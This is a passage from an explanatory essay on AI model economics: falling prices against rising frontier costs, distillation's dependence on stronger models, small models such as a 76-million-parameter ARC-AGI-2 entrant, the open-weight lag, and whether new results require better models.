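The prices described earlier support Denain on tasks that models can already do, while the rising cost of record performance supports Ord's concern about the newest tasks. Both can be right, because a user who always wants the best result moves on to a new and expensive level of performance before the old one gets cheap. Denain adds that the decline in prices may slow, since models below some size may never become good general agents.

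Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may explain why mathematics and software scores rose with less extra spending than GPQA scores, though they did not test this. If they are right, it would count against Ord's view that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making outputs longer.

### Do cheap models depend on frontier models?

Distillation depends on a stronger model, and Denain points out that each new frontier model can produce reasoning for cheaper models to imitate. If frontier models stopped improving, small models could keep catching up for a while, but they would have no new, stronger models to learn from.

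Other methods need a capable model, though not necessarily a frontier one. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, started with an open 176-billion-parameter Qwen model, removed some of its experts and stored the rest in 3 bits. Frieder also trained a drafter on the agent's own work and had the agent keep notes and reusable programs in files. The system scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, running for up to nine hours on one GPU without internet access. Frieder credits the combination rather than any single component.

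That is about ten times what was scored on the standard harness in July by GPT-5.6 Sol, then the leading frontier model on the benchmark. But Sol had already reached 95 percent with the specialised harness. The sets of games differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests Sol was still ahead when both had a good harness.

Some small models don't rely on a larger one. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The previous year's competition winner scored 24.03 percent on the private test, and ARC Prize lists 23.5 percent for Beam 1.0, a general model released in October 2026. The small model's result is evidence against the claim that inexpensive models perform well only because of frontier models, though it covers just one kind of puzzle.

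Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A steady lag would appear whether open developers learned from closed models' answers or discovered the same methods a little later. The short lag is sometimes taken as evidence of dependence on closed models, but researchers would need to know what was in the training data to tell which explanation is right.

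Open models' lag behind the frontier mainly means that a buyer who can wait a few months may be able to run a similarly capable model on hardware of their choice, and to choose from methods that closed models don't allow. The lag doesn't show that these or other methods can replace scaling, because Moonshot kept up with the frontier partly by training a much larger model than its last one.

### Catching up and reaching something new

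*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 a year. The individual estimates range from 2 to 400, and the researchers call the method quite unreliable. Matching an earlier model is also easier because developers have benchmarks that show whether they have reached its performance, and often a stronger model's answers to train on.

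There are no such answers for an unsolved problem. These methods can still extend what a model does when the model has some chance of success on each part and a good check can find the successes. This happened in the million-step Towers of Hanoi experiment and when OSVerify helped prove new conjectures.

OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026, by contrast, came from a new internal model. This suggests that better models remain important for reaching new results. It does not show that size alone made the difference, since new models also benefit from better data, algorithms and reinforcement learning. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give an older and a newer model the same harness, verifier and computing budget on unsolved problems, then repeat the comparison with models that differ only in size.
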